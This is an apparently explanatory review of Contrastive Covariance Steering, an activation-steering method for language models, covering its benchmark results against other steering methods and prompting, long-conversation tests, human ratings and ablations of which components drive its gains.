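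In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, spectral editing raised accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 36.96% to 39.41%. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the linear version raised accuracy only from 43.02% to 43.80%. A version that first passes the activations through a non-linear function reached 56.17%, so most of the improvement on BBQ came from the non-linearity.

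### Results on three models

Xenos and colleagues compared Contrastive Covariance Steering with six other steering methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The four benchmarks cover truthfulness, the AxBench concepts, five personality traits and seven emotions. The table gives most of the Gemma results. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
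|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| PCA on the target class | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Spectral editing | 79.7 | 0.24 | 61.7 | 24.8 |
| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, k = 32 and r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

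Linear-AcT shifts and rescales each coordinate so that activations of one class match those of another. The tuned version of Contrastive Covariance Steering beat the six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead over the next best method was 48% to 70% on AxBench and 13% to 27% on emotions, but only 0.2 points for personality traits in Llama.

Tuning gave the method an advantage because k and r could be chosen for each concept along with the strength, while the mean difference had only the strength to tune. The researchers chose k and r by cross-validation but picked the strength that gave the best final score, which makes all the methods' scores somewhat optimistic. The fixed setting is a fairer comparison, and it still won in 10 of the 12 combinations. Both losses were on personality traits.

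For personality and emotion, the researchers counted only responses at steering strengths where fluency and task relevance both averaged at least 85 out of 100. When they raised this threshold to 90, Linear-AcT did better on personality traits, with an average gain of 25% over no steering compared with 17%. However, Linear-AcT's average omits one trait in Gemma because no strength met the threshold for it.

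TruthfulQA comes closest to testing ΔΣ directly. If truthful and untruthful sentences are the only two classes, as the benchmark's design suggests, the target's displacement has the same direction as the mean difference. The rise from 84.8 to 92.2 in Gemma would then come entirely from the projection. The fixed setting, which by the two-class derivation projects the mean difference onto the 32 leading eigenvectors of ΔΣ, scored 89.3. Cross-validation also chose r = 1 in five of the six TruthfulQA runs across the three models. These results suggest that variance-change directions can improve a steering vector even when none of them would be a good steering vector alone.

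### Prompting and long conversations

On AxBench, prompting the model to include a concept scored between 0.97 and 1.05 in the three models, well above every steering method. Prompting also came first in the original AxBench experiments, with an average of 0.894. On the other three benchmarks, Contrastive Covariance Steering did better than prompting in every model.

Part of the gap on AxBench may come from adding the vector at similar relative strength to every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes some tokens' activations strongly and barely affects others. They trained small models to estimate the right strength for each token from its activation, and report that this steering compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. Their method still adds a single direction at each layer it changes, so in principle it could use a filtered one.

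The filtered vector overtook prompting over long conversations. Xenos and colleagues ran 30 conversations of 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, covering five concepts, and measured how many replies were fluent and expressed the concept. They averaged the results over the first three turns and over the last three.

| Method | First turns | Last turns |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 93% | 80% |
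| Prompting | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% |
| Mean difference | 36% | 10% |

The two leading methods declined for different reasons. With prompting, every reply stayed fluent but fewer expressed the concept. Nearly every reply expressed the concept with the filtered vector, but the share of fluent replies fell from 98% to 83%. The measure doesn't include whether later replies answered the user's question, so it favours a method that pushes the concept too hard.

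### Human ratings

Most of these scores come from a language model judge, so Xenos and colleagues asked 23 people to rate 296 AxBench responses from five methods, without telling them which method produced each one. People and the judge ranked the methods in the same order, and both gave Contrastive Covariance Steering an average of 1.01. In direct comparisons on the same instruction, it beat each alternative, including no steering, 58% to 67% of the time.

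Agreement on single responses was weaker. The rank correlation between people and the judge was 0.55 for the presence of the concept but 0.19 for fluency, partly because people gave 77% of responses the top fluency rating. Of the 296 responses, 202 had only one rater. The study is much stronger evidence for the ranking of the methods than for any individual score. People also rated the steered response as less relevant than the unsteered one on 41% of instructions.

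### Which part does the work

Xenos and colleagues measured how much the projection contributes by applying it to two starting vectors on AxBench. It raised the score of the ordinary mean difference by 0.28 to 0.36, and that of the displacement from the grand mean by 0.17 to 0.19. The displacement scored higher than the mean difference even without the projection, and the projected displacement scored highest in all three models. Measuring from the grand mean and projecting therefore both contribute to the improvement.

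The number of other classes also matters, though a few are enough. For each of 20 target concepts, the researchers started with only the target and a set of concept-free texts, then added up to 50 other concepts. The score improved markedly with the first 5 to 10 additions, reached 0.811 with 10 and 0.814 with 20, and fell with 50. Each added class changes both the grand mean and the scatter that the method subtracts, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two caused the improvement.

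The values of r chosen by cross-validation make the role of the subtraction less clear. In 7 of the 36 combinations of model and personality trait or emotion, r was 0, so the other classes' scatter had no effect and the filter kept the directions along which the target lies furthest from the grand mean or varies most. For some AxBench concepts, r was 100 or more, which makes the filter favour directions along which the other classes hardly scatter.

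No experiment in the paper or its appendices replaces the scatter matrices with covariance matrices. Outside the two-class case, it is therefore unknown whether the filter works because the target varies more than the other classes along the directions it keeps or because the class means differ. This would be easy to test by computing the eigenvectors from Σ_c instead of S_c, projecting the same displacement δ_t onto them, and tuning k, r and the strength in the same way. A second comparison, using the leading principal components of all the classes pooled, would show whether the subtraction is needed or whether any high-variance subspace would work.
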